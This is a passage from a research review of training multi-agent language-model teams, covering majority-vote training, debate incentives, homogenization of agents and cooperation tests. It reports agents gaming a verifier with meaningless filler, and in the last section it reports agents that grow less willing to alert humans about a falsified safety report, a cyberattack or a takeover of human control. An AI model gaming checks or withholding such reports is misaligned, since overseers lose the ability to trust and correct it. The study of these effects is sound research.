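This method can train a model toward a wrong answer when most agents agree on it. In one debate, three agents had to work out how far a car could go on a 12-gallon tank if it had used 4 gallons to travel 100 miles. Two answered 48 miles, and the third correctly answered 300. The method would make 48 the target and teach the model to avoid the correct explanation. Across 742 problems, 68% of the responses on the majority's side were right, compared with 28% of those on the minority's side. The majority was therefore a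 useful guide, but nearly a third of the responses that training would favour were wrong.

The largest reported change in agreement came from a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that trained with DPO on school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents agree | 13.4 | 43.4 |
| No two agents agree | 45.6 | 19.8 |
| Responses without a readable answer | 13.8 | 0.6 |
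| Accuracy of the debate's final vote | 49.6 | 58.5 |
| Accuracy of one agent answering alone | 23.0 | 43.9 |

Full agreement rose by 30 points and the team's accuracy by nine. Some of the extra agreement came from agents learning to finish their answers within the 256-token limit. That doesn't explain all of the improvement, because when one model was tested with a limit high enough that no answers were cut off, its accuracy and the agreement between its repeated answers to the same problem both rose by about 25 points.

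Training on majority answers, some of which are wrong, did about as well on average across models and methods as training on true answers. With DPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama team improved from 32.8% on competition mathematics to 60.8% when it trained on majorities and 61.8% when it trained on true answers. The gap was sometimes larger. With GRPO, the small Qwen team reached 51.8% on GSM8K with majorities and 60.4% with true answers.

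These average gains in accuracy could still hide harm on problems where the majority was wrong at the start, just as GLM-4.6's almost unchanged accuracy hid six collapses. Samanta and colleagues do not report results separately for problems with a wrong initial majority, so we don't know how often the training led a correct minority to give up its answer.

### What happens when the majority is wrong?

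A simple model shows how training on majorities could increase agreement without increasing accuracy. Suppose each question has two possible answers and three agents answer independently, each with probability p of being right. The majority is right when all three agents are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote among three independent agents is right 64.8% of the time if each agent is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

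Now suppose half the questions are the easier kind and half are the harder kind, and each round of training makes an agent exactly as accurate as the previous round's majority.

| Rounds of training | Accuracy, easier questions (%) | Accuracy, harder questions (%) | Average accuracy (%) | All three agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 | 64.8 | 35.2 | 50.0 | 31.6 |
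| 2 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| 3 | 80.3 | 19.7 | 50.0 | 52.6 |

The agents all agree nearly twice as often, but their average accuracy stays the same. They become more confident in the answers they already favored, right or wrong. If most questions were harder ones, where the agents tend to favor a wrong answer, average accuracy would fall.

Agents can reach the right answer more easily on real mathematics problems than in this simple model, because there are many possible wrong answers. If 40% of answers are right and the rest are spread over a dozen different mistakes, the right answer is still the most common. This may partly explain why the small Qwen model's debates reached the right answer about half the time, even though one agent alone managed it only 23% of the time. But the simple model overstates the agents' chances in another way, because copies of one language model tend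 to make the same mistakes.

### When a single model trains on its own votes

The clearest drops in accuracy after training on majority votes come from single models, not teams. Samanta and colleagues compared GRPO and DPO as ways to train a model towards the most common of several separate answers, without debate. The last column shows DPO training on the results of a debate. All scores are for one model answering GSM8K problems alone.

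| Model | Before (%) | GRPO, separate answers (%) | DPO, separate answers (%) | DPO, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2B | 26.4 | 50.9 | 42.3 | 50.2 |
| Llama, 3B | 72.8 | 50.5 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| Phi, 4B | 76.4 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Llama, 8B | 67.8 | 54.3 | 80.7 | 86.0 |

GRPO lowered the accuracy of the two Llama models by 22 and 14 points. At least part of the problem probably lay in how GRPO trained these models, not in wrong majority votes. Both models improved when DPO trained them on the same kind of votes, and in a related experiment, GRPO lowered the smaller Llama's accuracy from 57.3% to 54.9% even when it trained on the true answers.

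Majority votes create a special risk for GRPO if the program updates the target during training. A model can then earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. A group of equal rewards gives GRPO no learning signal, so training would not correct the mistake.

### Rewarding agents for changing their minds well

The MAPoRL method rewards agents for being right instead of for agreeing. In *MAPoRL2*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model, the *verifier*, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, using solutions they had labelled by comparing final answers with known ones. The verifier judged about 91% of GSM8K solutions correctly. It scores each agent's answer at each turn of a debate. An agent's reward for a turn can include the scores of its later answers as well as its current one, which gives it a reason to write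 something that will help it improve. Another version of the reward also counts teammates' later answers.

The researchers trained two agents together, both based on the small model Phi-3-mini, and tested the resulting models in teams of three. They trained the agents only on the second and third turns, when agents can see one another's answers. The table shows what happened to individual agents' answers in the second turn, not to the team's majority answer.

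| Task and change | Untrained (% of all answers) | Trained (% of all answers) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, right to wrong | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K, wrong to right | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| Logical inference (ANLI), right to wrong | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Logical inference (ANLI), wrong to right | 7.6 | 12.7 |

On GSM8K, untrained agents abandoned 13% of their right answers, and trained agents abandoned 3%. Trained agents also fixed 44% of their wrong answers, compared with 32% for untrained agents. A developer would want both improvements from debate training, and no method of stopping the debate early can achieve both. In logical inference, trained agents abandoned slightly more right answers but fixed many more wrong ones.

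The trained models did no better than the original model when they saw only the question, so they had not simply learned more mathematics. They may have become better at checking their own earlier work rather than at learning from their teammates. Letting them revise without seeing their teammates' answers, as Li and colleagues did with untrained models, would test this.

Imitation worked much less well. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,280 of its best debates, accuracy in the third turn fell by 11 points. Samanta and colleagues found that imitating the majority's responses usually helped a team little and sometimes made it worse.

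### Do incentives for correction and persuasion help?

MAPoRL can also add a bonus when an agent changes its answer from wrong to right, and an equal penalty when it changes from right to wrong. Their size is set by α₁ when the majority was right, which encourages agents to accept good advice, and by α₀ when the majority was wrong, which encourages them to resist bad advice. Park and colleagues tested each setting in two-turn debates.

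| Change in an agent's answer | No incentive (%) | α₁ = 2 (%) | α₀ = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong, majority right | 5.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Wrong to right, majority right | 22.9 | 21.9 | 22.7 |
| Right to wrong, majority wrong | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Wrong to right, majority wrong | 12.4 | 12.6 | 12.4 |

With α₁, agents abandoned correct answers half as often when the majority shared them. The bottom two rows matter more for consensus collapse, but α₀, which was meant to improve them, made no difference. The paper reports a small improvement from α₀, but the shares it lists for each kind of change don't support this. Holding out against a wrong majority may be harder to learn, because the agent has to recognize a mistake that most of its teammates have made.

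Two further settings, β₁ and β₀, reward an agent for persuasion when the majority changes from wrong to right after its answer, and penalize it when the majority changes from right to wrong. β₁ applies if the agent's own answer was right, and β₀ applies if it was wrong. β₀ is meant to encourage wrong answers that contain a useful idea, such as a promising first step, but it could also reward mistakes. If the majority is wrong and about to correct itself, then with β₀ at 2 and β₁ at 0, a wrong answer earns a bonus of 2 and a right one earns no bonus. The verifier's score can favour the right answer by at most 1, so the wrong answer earns more overall. In the experiments, these settings changed the share of each kind of transition by less than one percentage point, apart from one figure that looks like a misprint.

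Agents can also game the verifier. Some wrote meaningless text to meet a minimum length, so the researchers had to add penalties and a check on the reasoning.

### A partner that resists bad suggestions

Training that doesn't reward agreement can also discourage agents from giving in. In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) trained a model to work with a partner whose suggestions might be good or bad. The partner was a fixed copy of GPT-4o, so this was not joint training.

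One of their tasks uses four cards showing U, S, 8 and 9. The team has to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is U and 9, because an odd number behind the U or a vowel behind the 9 would break the rule. Suppose the partner suggests turning over the 8. The suggestion sounds reasonable but is useless, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. A model that tends to give in will turn the 8 over anyway.

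The method, called ICR (Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer), trains the model on its success at the task and adds a penalty for being swayed. The program compares how likely the model is to write its reply under two sets of instructions. One is the ordinary set, and the other adds a warning that the partner's suggestion will definitely not help. The penalty is

λ × KL(reply with ordinary instructions ‖ reply with the warning)

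where KL is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model therefore pays for changing its reply merely because a partner suggested it, but it can still come out ahead if the suggestion is good enough.

Suppose that, with the warning, the model would turn over the 9 with probability 0.1, and that a good suggestion raises this to 0.6. If turning over the 9 earns 1 point, following the suggestion adds 0.5 points on average. The penalty is λ times the divergence, which is about 0.75 here. With λ at 0.2, the penalty is 0.15, less than the gain. With λ at 1, it is 0.75, more than the gain. Following a bad suggestion earns nothing, so it isn't worthwhile at either setting. When Nath and Krishnaswamy varied λ in the card task, 0.2 worked best, and at 1 the model put consistency ahead of solving the task.

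Over 100 card-task conversations, the ICR-trained model reached an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.82 for DPO. On another task, working out the weights of coloured blocks, it scored 14.1, compared with 7.4 and 9.6. That score is the share of the team's conclusions that are right multiplied by the number it agrees on, so a team can raise it by agreeing on more things as well as by being right more often. In the card task, the ICR model also did best on the paper's measure of "common ground", which counts new kinds of solution that come up during the conversation. This suggests that it didn't reach its answers by closing off discussion.

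Nath and Krishnaswamy left agreement out of the training reward because, in preliminary experiments, rewarding consensus often made agents' conclusions less accurate, though they give no figures. Their main results don't separate good suggestions from bad ones, so the model may have improved partly by ignoring its partner more often. That could work well with a partner that gives poor advice, but if every agent in a jointly trained team learned to hold out, the team would avoid premature agreement and also stop correcting its members' mistakes.

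## Do agents trained together come to reason alike?

Agents can make the same mistake without persuading one another. Two copies of a model with the same blind spot can miss the same bug even if they never exchange a message. Joint training might make this worse by reinforcing whatever approach worked first, or it might teach agents to compensate for one another's weaknesses. Most of the evidence comes from teams that weren't trained together.

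### Three kinds of similarity

Two agents may give similar answers or use similar reasoning. A single agent may also write nearly the same response each time it attempts a problem. Agents may also have *correlated errors*, meaning they tend to fail on the same problems, whether or not they give the same wrong answer.

Correlated errors matter most when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If a solver and a checker each miss 20% of bugs independently, only 4% get past both. If they always miss the same bugs, 20% get past both, the same as with no checker.

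Agents resemble one another for three main reasons: they share a base model, they read one another's messages, and training reinforces the same successful patterns. Studies of untrained teams can provide evidence only about the first two.

### How many independent agents is a team worth?

Let r be the correlation between agents. It is 0 if one agent's success says nothing about another's, and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. If each of N agents is right with probability p, the share of them that is right has a variance of

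p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)r)

With independent agents, r is 0 and the variance is p(1 − p)/N. The *effective team size* is the number of independent agents that would have the same variance as the real team:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Correlation, r | 3 agents | 10 agents | 30 agents | Limit for a very large team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 30 | None |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
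| 0.85 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The two higher correlations come from debates between up to 30 untrained copies of Qwen2.5-7B in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026). The correlation was 0.56 on arithmetic word problems (GSM-Hard) and 0.85 on multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard). Ringelmann was a French engineer who found that people each pull less hard on a rope as their group grows.

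These two values measure how varied the agents' answers were, not how often the agents failed together, and the two measures can differ widely. When 30 agents revised their arithmetic answers without seeing anyone else's, they produced the equivalent of about six distinct answers. They were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent agents when answers were scored just as right or wrong, because most of the variety was among wrong answers.

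Even agents with nothing in common will have correlated errors if some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and every agent gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. The correlation is then 0.19 even if the agents' mistakes on any given question are independent, and ten agents are equivalent to 3.7 uncorrelated ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna tried to remove this effect by adjusting for the agents' accuracy on each question before discussion. On MMLU-Hard, the remaining correlation was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after agents revised alone, and 0.04 after they read irrelevant messages. The adjustment is rough, since it also counts any gain in accuracy between rounds as correlation.

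### How much comes from the model, and how much from messages?

Agreement before any discussion shows how much the base model contributes. On the table's scale, 1 means all 30 untrained agents give the same answer.

| Questions | Before discussion | After debate | After revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

Debate made the copies more alike on the arithmetic problems, but it could hardly do so on the multiple-choice questions, where they already agreed almost completely. Agents agreed more when they read more teammates or read them over more rounds, and agreement depended mainly on the number of teammates multiplied by the number of rounds. Agents that revised alone stayed more varied, but this did little to improve the team's vote. The vote was right on 28.2% of the arithmetic problems after revising alone and 26.4% after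 debate, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) separated the two sources by running the same untrained agents in groups and alone. In each run, 25 copies of a small open model, with assigned occupations and opinions, wrote about a contested topic such as immigration for ten rounds. Agents read some or all of the others' latest arguments in the group runs, and only their own in the solo runs. Another model scored each argument from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and the researchers calculated the variance of the scores.

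Groups ended less diverse than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 comparisons. But the solo agents' variance also fell by 44% on average, from 0.57 to 0.32, while in groups it fell to 0.11. Agents with no contact therefore lost somewhat more than half as much variance as agents in groups. Almost all of the solo loss came in the second round, and part of it may be due to the instructions. In the first round, but not later, the agents were instructed to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinions.

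In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side, and opinions became more extreme on average instead of settling on a compromise. These topics have no correct answer, so the experiment measures a narrower range of opinions, not a rise in shared errors.

### Shared errors and a bias that outlasts its source

In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for practical harm from similarity in untrained teams. In one test, an agent wrote code and four others reviewed it for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. The first agent then revised the code, and this process ran for five rounds. The reviewers' scores became more alike over the rounds, but teamwork still reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to 50%.

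Some types of flaw became more common in the code that reviewers approved, including one that lets an attacker redirect users to another website. The same types also became more common in teams built from different models, which suggests that the models share blind spots. However, the mix of approved code changes from round to round as reviewers become more generous, so a flaw can become more common in it even if the reviewers' errors are no more correlated than before. Having each reviewer judge the same programs separately would test for shared blind spots more directly.

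In their second test, four agents scored résumés that differed only in details suggesting gender or ethnicity. For two rounds, one agent had instructions to favour stereotypical candidates. The bias spread to the others and remained after the researchers removed the instructions. Agents in this team read one another's earlier assessments, so they still read the biased ones. A developer who finds a faulty agent may therefore need to restart the discussion as well as replace the agent.

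### Does a team reward make agents more alike?

Training can make agents reason more alike or less alike, depending on what earns the reward. Suppose a bug is in file X 60% of the time and in file Y otherwise, and each of two agents has time to search one file. An agent trained alone learns to search X, so two such agents find the bug 60% of the time. But if the agents train together and are rewarded whenever either finds the bug, they earn the most by searching different files, because then they always find it.

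Whether they can learn to split up depends on whether they differ from each other or can communicate. If the agents share weights, have the same instructions and can't communicate, they have no way to settle which one should search Y. The best they can do is to choose at random, each searching X 60% of the time, and together they then find the bug 76% of the time. Separate weights, different instructions or a single message would let them do better. Avalon-M1's agents share weights but have different instructions, and they became more specialized during training.

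Samanta and colleagues found that training agents to match their team's majority has the opposite effect. Even a reward for correct answers can narrow a team's methods. If one method succeeds on 60% of problems and another on 50%, training will favour the first unless the agent can tell which problems need the second. The second method may then disappear, along with the ability to solve problems that require it.

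### A search team whose attempts grew alike

*End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of narrowing in a jointly trained team. A rewriter turned each question into search queries, a reranker chose useful documents from the results, and an answerer wrote the answer. All three shared the weights of one Llama-3.1-8B model. Training rewarded them for how closely the final answer matched the correct one and penalized them for faulty formats and excessive length.

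During training, the program compared several attempts at the same question. The researchers measured how much the wording of these attempts overlapped for each role, and found that the overlap rose for all three roles. The rewriter's overlap reached about 0.7 by steps 25 to 30 of a 176-step run, but the graph rescales each role's values to run from 0 to 1, so the actual amount of overlap is unclear.

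This is similarity between repeated attempts by one agent. It doesn't show that the rewriter came to reason like the answerer, or that their errors became correlated. But it can make other agents' outputs more similar across attempts too. If the rewriter sends the same queries every time, the reranker gets the same documents, and its choices may become more alike even if the reranker itself hasn't changed.

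Chen, Yang and colleagues interpret the change as useful convergence. The rewriter settled on two queries, the reranker on two or three documents, and the answerer on short answers. The team's accuracy kept improving after the rewriter's attempts had become alike. On the training benchmark, the team's score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 21 to 49 out of 100 under one version of the method. The same team also improved on two sets of questions it had not trained on, so it had done more than memorize answers.

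The penalties caused part of the convergence. With a reward for the final answer alone, the rewriter wrote about six queries instead of two, and the score was 44 instead of about 50. The penalties therefore narrowed how the agents worked, but the variety they removed was not useful.

But rising accuracy does not rule out *entropy collapse*, as the researchers acknowledge. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the things it might write. In an entropy collapse, nearly all the probability goes to one option, and the model rarely tries the others. Suppose the rewriter uses one kind of query 99% of the time. In about 96% of groups of four attempts, all four will use that kind, so training will rarely show whether another kind works better. Accuracy can rise during the collapse and then level off too early.

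A developer could test whether convergence has done harm by giving the team many attempts at each question, before and after training. Suppose training raises success on a single attempt from 40% to 60%, but lowers the share of questions that the team solves at least once in 20 attempts from 85% to 70%. The team has become more reliable, but it now misses some questions it used to solve. If both figures rise, the convergence has probably done no harm.

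### Training each agent on its own answers

One way to keep agents different is to give each its own weights and training data. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) started with identical copies of a model. Three became generators, which write first answers, and three became critics, which revise answers after reading a summary of the others' responses. The training target was the team's most common final answer, whether or not it was correct, as in Samanta and colleagues' method.

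Each generator then trained only on its own first answers that matched the target. Each critic trained on its own records of debates that ended in the target answer, including some that started with a wrong answer and some that were right throughout. The agents were therefore trained jointly by imitation, with no team reward.

Between the end of the first round of training and the end of the fifth, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% for Mistral. When the researchers instead trained one model on the team's answers and used copies of it in every role, accuracy levelled off after the first round and then fell.

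They measured diversity in two ways. The first was how unlikely one critic's responses were according to another critic's probabilities, which increased over the rounds. The second was the distance between embeddings of the responses, which are numerical representations of their meaning. This distance held steady for the separate agents and fell sharply for the single model. But when one model plays every role, similarity between agents is just similarity between its repeated attempts, so the comparison partly reflects the number of models each method uses. Both measures can also pick up differences in style, and neither shows whether the agents made different mistakes.

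The researchers' ablations suggest that separate generators alone did not produce the gain, at least in the first round. The table gives accuracy on the mathematics problems.

| Base model | Untrained debate (%) | One trained model in every role (%) | Separate generators, no trained critics (%) | Separate generators and critics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 58.8 |
| Mistral | 18.2 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 22.5 |
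| Llama-3 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

Teams with separate generators but no trained critics never outperformed a team that used a single trained model throughout. Adding trained critics gave the best result with every base model. The critics were trained to correct mistakes, so the benefit may have come from learning a different task rather than from reasoning differently. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so some of the individual gaps are uncertain, but the pattern is the same in all four rows. Subramaniam and colleagues don't report this breakdown for the later rounds, when the single model's loss of diversity would matter most.

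The method is also expensive, since the developer has to train and run several models. The paper suggests sharing weights to reduce the training cost, but that would remove some of the separation the method depends on.

### Mixing models, rewarding difference and answering first

Copies trained separately still share a common origin. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses *heterogeneous state* for models with the same design but different weights, and *heterogeneous model* for a deeper kind of difference. Using different base models should reduce the blind spots that agents share from the start, but in untrained teams the benefit has been small. When Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced 30 copies of Qwen with an equal mix of Qwen, Llama and Ministral, the effective team size, measured by the variety of answers after debate, rose from 1.12 to 1.34 on MMLU-Hard and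 from 1.79 to 2.25 on GSM-Hard. Their fitted curve put the mixed team's limit on MMLU-Hard at 1.86, well above the 1.34 that 30 agents reached. Ganesh and colleagues found that mixed teams still had the same problems in the code and hiring tests.

Rewarding agents for being different is riskier. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried 13 ways to keep small groups of models from drifting into a narrow range of topics during long conversations with no set task. Only reinforcement learning with a reward for diversity clearly increased the difference between separate conversations, but the models did this by repeating different nonsense in each one. The range of topics within a conversation did not reliably grow.

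Vocabulary is an even worse measure of diversity. When Kong and colleagues made word choice in untrained models as random as their settings allowed, one model used 36 times as many different words, while the range of meanings in its conversations shrank. Rewarding difference only when the answer is right would be safer, but agents could still earn the reward by rewording the same solution. Rewarding an agent for solving problems that its teammates fail on would be closer to what the developer wants.

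Having every agent answer before it reads any messages takes very little extra work. It prevents copying in the first answer, and Nguyen and colleagues found that in medical agent teams without joint training, votes cast before discussion are a better guide to whether an answer is right. It can't remove blind spots that come from the base model or stop joint training from making the first answers more alike, so a developer should track how often agents' first answers are wrong on the same questions as training proceeds.

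Changing the instructions mostly delays the loss of variance. Fadel and colleagues tried three sets of changes, one of which hid who wrote each argument and accepted a change of opinion only if the agent moved the same way when it read the arguments in two different orders. All three left untrained groups with more variance at the end, but none prevented the loss, and the groups mostly took about one round longer to lose half their variance.

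### When does diversity help?

A different agent improves a majority vote only if it is accurate enough and its teammates sometimes disagree with each other. Suppose a third agent joins two that are each right 80% of the time, and there are two possible answers. The table shows how often the majority is right if the third agent's errors are independent of the others'.

| Accuracy of the third agent (%) | First two agents independent (%) | First two always agree (%) |
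|---|---|---|
| 80 | 89.6 | 80 |
| 50 | 80.0 | 80 |
| 40 | 76.8 | 80 |

An accurate third agent raises the team's accuracy by almost ten points if the first two make independent errors, but it can't outvote two agents that always agree. A third agent that is right only half the time adds nothing, and a less accurate one lowers the team's accuracy. This may be one reason mixing models often disappoints, since the less familiar model may also be the weaker one.

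Diversity is much more valuable when the team can check its answers. Suppose each of four agents has a 20% chance of finding a bug, and a test confirms whether it has. If their searches are independent, at least one succeeds 59% of the time. If they all search in the same way, they succeed 20% of the time. The failed searches use computing power, but the agents that miss the bug don't outvote the one that finds it.

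In open-ended work, more variety can mean lower quality. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had untrained teams write research proposals and measured their variety with the *Vendi score*, which estimates the number of distinct ideas in a collection. Teams of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.1 for variety and 7.9 out of 10 for quality, while teams playing experts from different fields scored 4.7 and 8.5. A laboratory that will test ten proposals and keep the best one may prefer the junior teams, but one that can test only one proposal may not. Adding agents did little to increase variety, as going from three agents to seven raised the Vendi score only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

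Some similarity is useful between agents with different jobs. A rewriter has to write queries that lead to documents the reranker can use, and both do better if they have learned the same conventions. But a checker that reasons exactly like the solver is much less useful. A developer can test for this by giving the checker actual mistakes from the solver and equally difficult ones from another model. If it catches far fewer of the solver's mistakes, the two share blind spots.

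## Does training on a shared reward carry over to cooperation and oversight?

Agents that share every reward gain nothing by competing with their teammates. Training them this way might teach them to cooperate in general, even when cooperating is worse for them individually, or it might only teach them to do whatever raises the team's score. Zarov and colleagues looked for wider effects in Avalon-M1-Mini. They saved ten versions of the model, called *checkpoints*, during its 200 training updates. They put copies of each checkpoint into social games and into scenarios where agents could report wrongdoing to humans, and ran each test 30 times per checkpoint.

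### Generous openings and empty final rounds

In the public-goods game, agents again pay into a common pot. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each agent does best by giving nothing.

| Training updates | Average contribution, no punishment (% of endowment) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 49 |
| 100 | 81 |
| 150 | 31 |
| 165 to 180 | 31–47 |
| 186 to 200 | 50–53 |

A developer who tested only the first and last checkpoints would have found almost no change. Agents at every checkpoint started generously, so the differences arose during play. Nobody contributed in the final round in 23% of runs at update 100, and in 71% of runs from update 150 onwards.

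When agents could punish one another, they contributed 94–97% at every checkpoint. These high contributions are weak evidence of goodwill, because a selfish agent that expects to be punished for withholding will also contribute. In the version of the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, a player can spend 1 point to take 3 from another. With seven players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player who withholds all 20 points gains about 15.4. If each of the other six spends 1 point to punish that player, it loses 18 and would have done better to contribute.

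### Caution or selfishness?

The *stag hunt* separates selfishness from distrust more clearly. Eight agents each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare always earns 4 points, while a stag earns more but only if at least six agents hunt it. Over training, the share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

If a successful hunt earns each hunter 10 points and a failed one earns nothing, an agent that cares only about its own points should hunt the stag when it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that at least five others will join. If each of the other seven joins with probability 98%, success is almost certain. If each joins with probability 56%, the chance of success is only 34%, so the hare is the better choice. The agents could therefore abandon the stag because they trusted one another less, without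 becoming any more selfish. In the public-goods game, by contrast, an agent earns more by withholding whatever the others do, so both selfishness and distrust can lower contributions.

Agents trained on the shared reward still did not learn from it to be cautious about their own payoffs. An agent that wanted the highest total for all eight should keep hunting the stag even if each of the others joins only 56% of the time. About 22% of the time, exactly five others would join, and its choice would make the hunt succeed and earn the group 56 more points. That gain outweighs the 4 points it would lose when the hunt failed anyway.

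The agents' written reasoning mostly fits this account. The share of agents that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to at least 96%. Openly self-interested language did not become more common, although agents wrote about 1,100 words each, up from 700. But most agents already mentioned safety when nearly all of them chose the stag, so their written reasoning doesn't fully explain why their choices changed.

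Some groups also failed more often than others. About half of the hunts succeeded, but only 24% would have if every agent had chosen the stag independently 56% of the time. Some groups probably kept hunting together while others gave up after an early failure, as some agents' reasoning suggests.

### Helping a teammate is not the same as giving something up

Cooperation did not decline in every setting. In a shared fishery, agents asked for close to the sustainable catch at every checkpoint, and the stock never collapsed. In a game between two teams, the share of tokens that agents spent harming the other team fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to 10–12%. Agents mostly kept the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team. They never put more than 1% into a pool that would have benefited both teams.

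During ordinary team tasks, the share of teams in which specialists offered to help their teammates rose from 10% to nearly 60%. Task attempts also became longer, but that explains little of the rise. If specialists had kept offering help at the same hourly rate, the longer attempts would have raised the share to only about 18%.

These results are compatible because helping a teammate can raise the helper's own reward. An agent that spends ten minutes fixing a teammate's bug receives a higher reward if the team then passes more tests, whereas an agent that contributes to a common pot gives up points. Avalon-M1's agents could learn to help teammates without learning to give up points for the group.

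### One training run and no control

The tests include 300 runs of each game, but all ten checkpoints come from one training run. A second model trained the same way might change differently, and the large swings in the public-goods game make this a real concern. Seven of the checkpoints come from the last 35 updates and the earliest comes after 50 updates, so the tests don't show how the model behaved before reinforcement learning.

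The shared reward may not have caused any of these changes, because Zarov and colleagues also lengthened the deadline and added new training environments over the same period. To isolate the effect of the shared reward, they would need to train the same starting model on the same tasks with individual rewards, and preferably repeat both training runs several times. Jha and colleagues trained a control team with individual rewards, but on much smaller tasks and without these games.

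There is also evidence that ordinary training can reduce cooperation even when models are not trained as a team. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models from seven open families at three stages of training. Base models have only learned to predict text. Developers then train them to imitate demonstrations, and later to produce answers that score well on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played games with one another for 200 rounds, seeing up to 40 past rounds. One of the games, Assurance, is a kind of stag hunt in which players choose between a sure payoff and a joint project that succeeds only if enough of them contribute.

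| Training stage | Contributed in the public-goods game (%) | Joined the project in Assurance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 58.2 | 86.8 |
| After demonstrations | 37.7 | 76.4 |
| After preferences or rewards | 37.0 | 78.0 |

These scores are averages over four payoff settings. Nearly all of the fall in both games came from training on demonstrations, before the models were trained on preferences or rewards. But the base models hardly responded to changes in the payoffs, so their higher scores may partly reflect a poor grasp of the games.

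Showing models 40 past rounds instead of two made them cooperate less, especially after training. Across six games, cooperation fell by about one percentage point in base models, eight in models trained on demonstrations and 11 in models trained on preferences or rewards. A single defection can spread if models respond to a partner's defection by defecting themselves and rarely return to cooperating. Avalon-M1's groups followed a similar pattern, starting generously and ending with empty pots.

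### Are better reasoners bound to free-ride?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues linked o1-mini's low contributions to its reasoning. The model also chose less often than Llama-3.3-70B to join a group that could punish its members, at 28% of decisions compared with nearly 100%.

However, higher contributions don't always leave a group better off. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed 12.6 of its 20 points but earned only 37 per round. At low effort it contributed 9.3 and earned 43.7. If nobody had contributed or punished, each player would have earned 40, including the separate budget for rewards and punishments. Punishment probably explains much of this loss, because spending 1 point to take 3 from someone else destroys 4 points in total. Punishment could likewise have reduced the earnings of Avalon-M1's agents, despite their high contributions.

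Those reasoning models are now old, and newer work doesn't support a simple rule that reasoning leads to free-riding. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its reasoning ability, size or generation. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated 69–72% of the time, and OpenAI's two newest small models 2–6% of the time. These differences arose without joint training.

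Newer reasoning models seem selective about when they cooperate. According to *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded more strongly to a partner's strategy than models without long reasoning did. All three also cooperated every time in a game where cooperating was the best choice whatever the partner did.

What a model is told about its partner also affects its choices. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models on a single prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by betraying the other. Under the standard rules, all but the oldest model betrayed their partner nearly every time. But when the instructions included a score for how similar the partner was, six models went from never cooperating at a score of 0% to always cooperating at a score of 100%. Teammates that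 share weights might therefore cooperate more if they are told they are copies.

### Refusing to do harm, but reporting it less

Zarov and colleagues also gave agents the chance to take control away from a human committee, sign a falsified safety report, or join other agents in a cyberattack. In every scenario, the agents could also alert a human outside the team. No agent took control or joined the attack, and at every checkpoint at least 99% of the agents asked to sign the report refused. However, the agents became less likely to alert the human outside the team.

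| Scenario and measure | After 50 updates (%) | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control: runs with a report | 100 | At most 7% from update 100 |
| Cyberattack: runs with a report | 77 | 0–3% from update 150 |
| Falsified safety report: agents that reported it | 68 | 36–38% at updates 165 and 170, 68% at 190, 53% at 200 |

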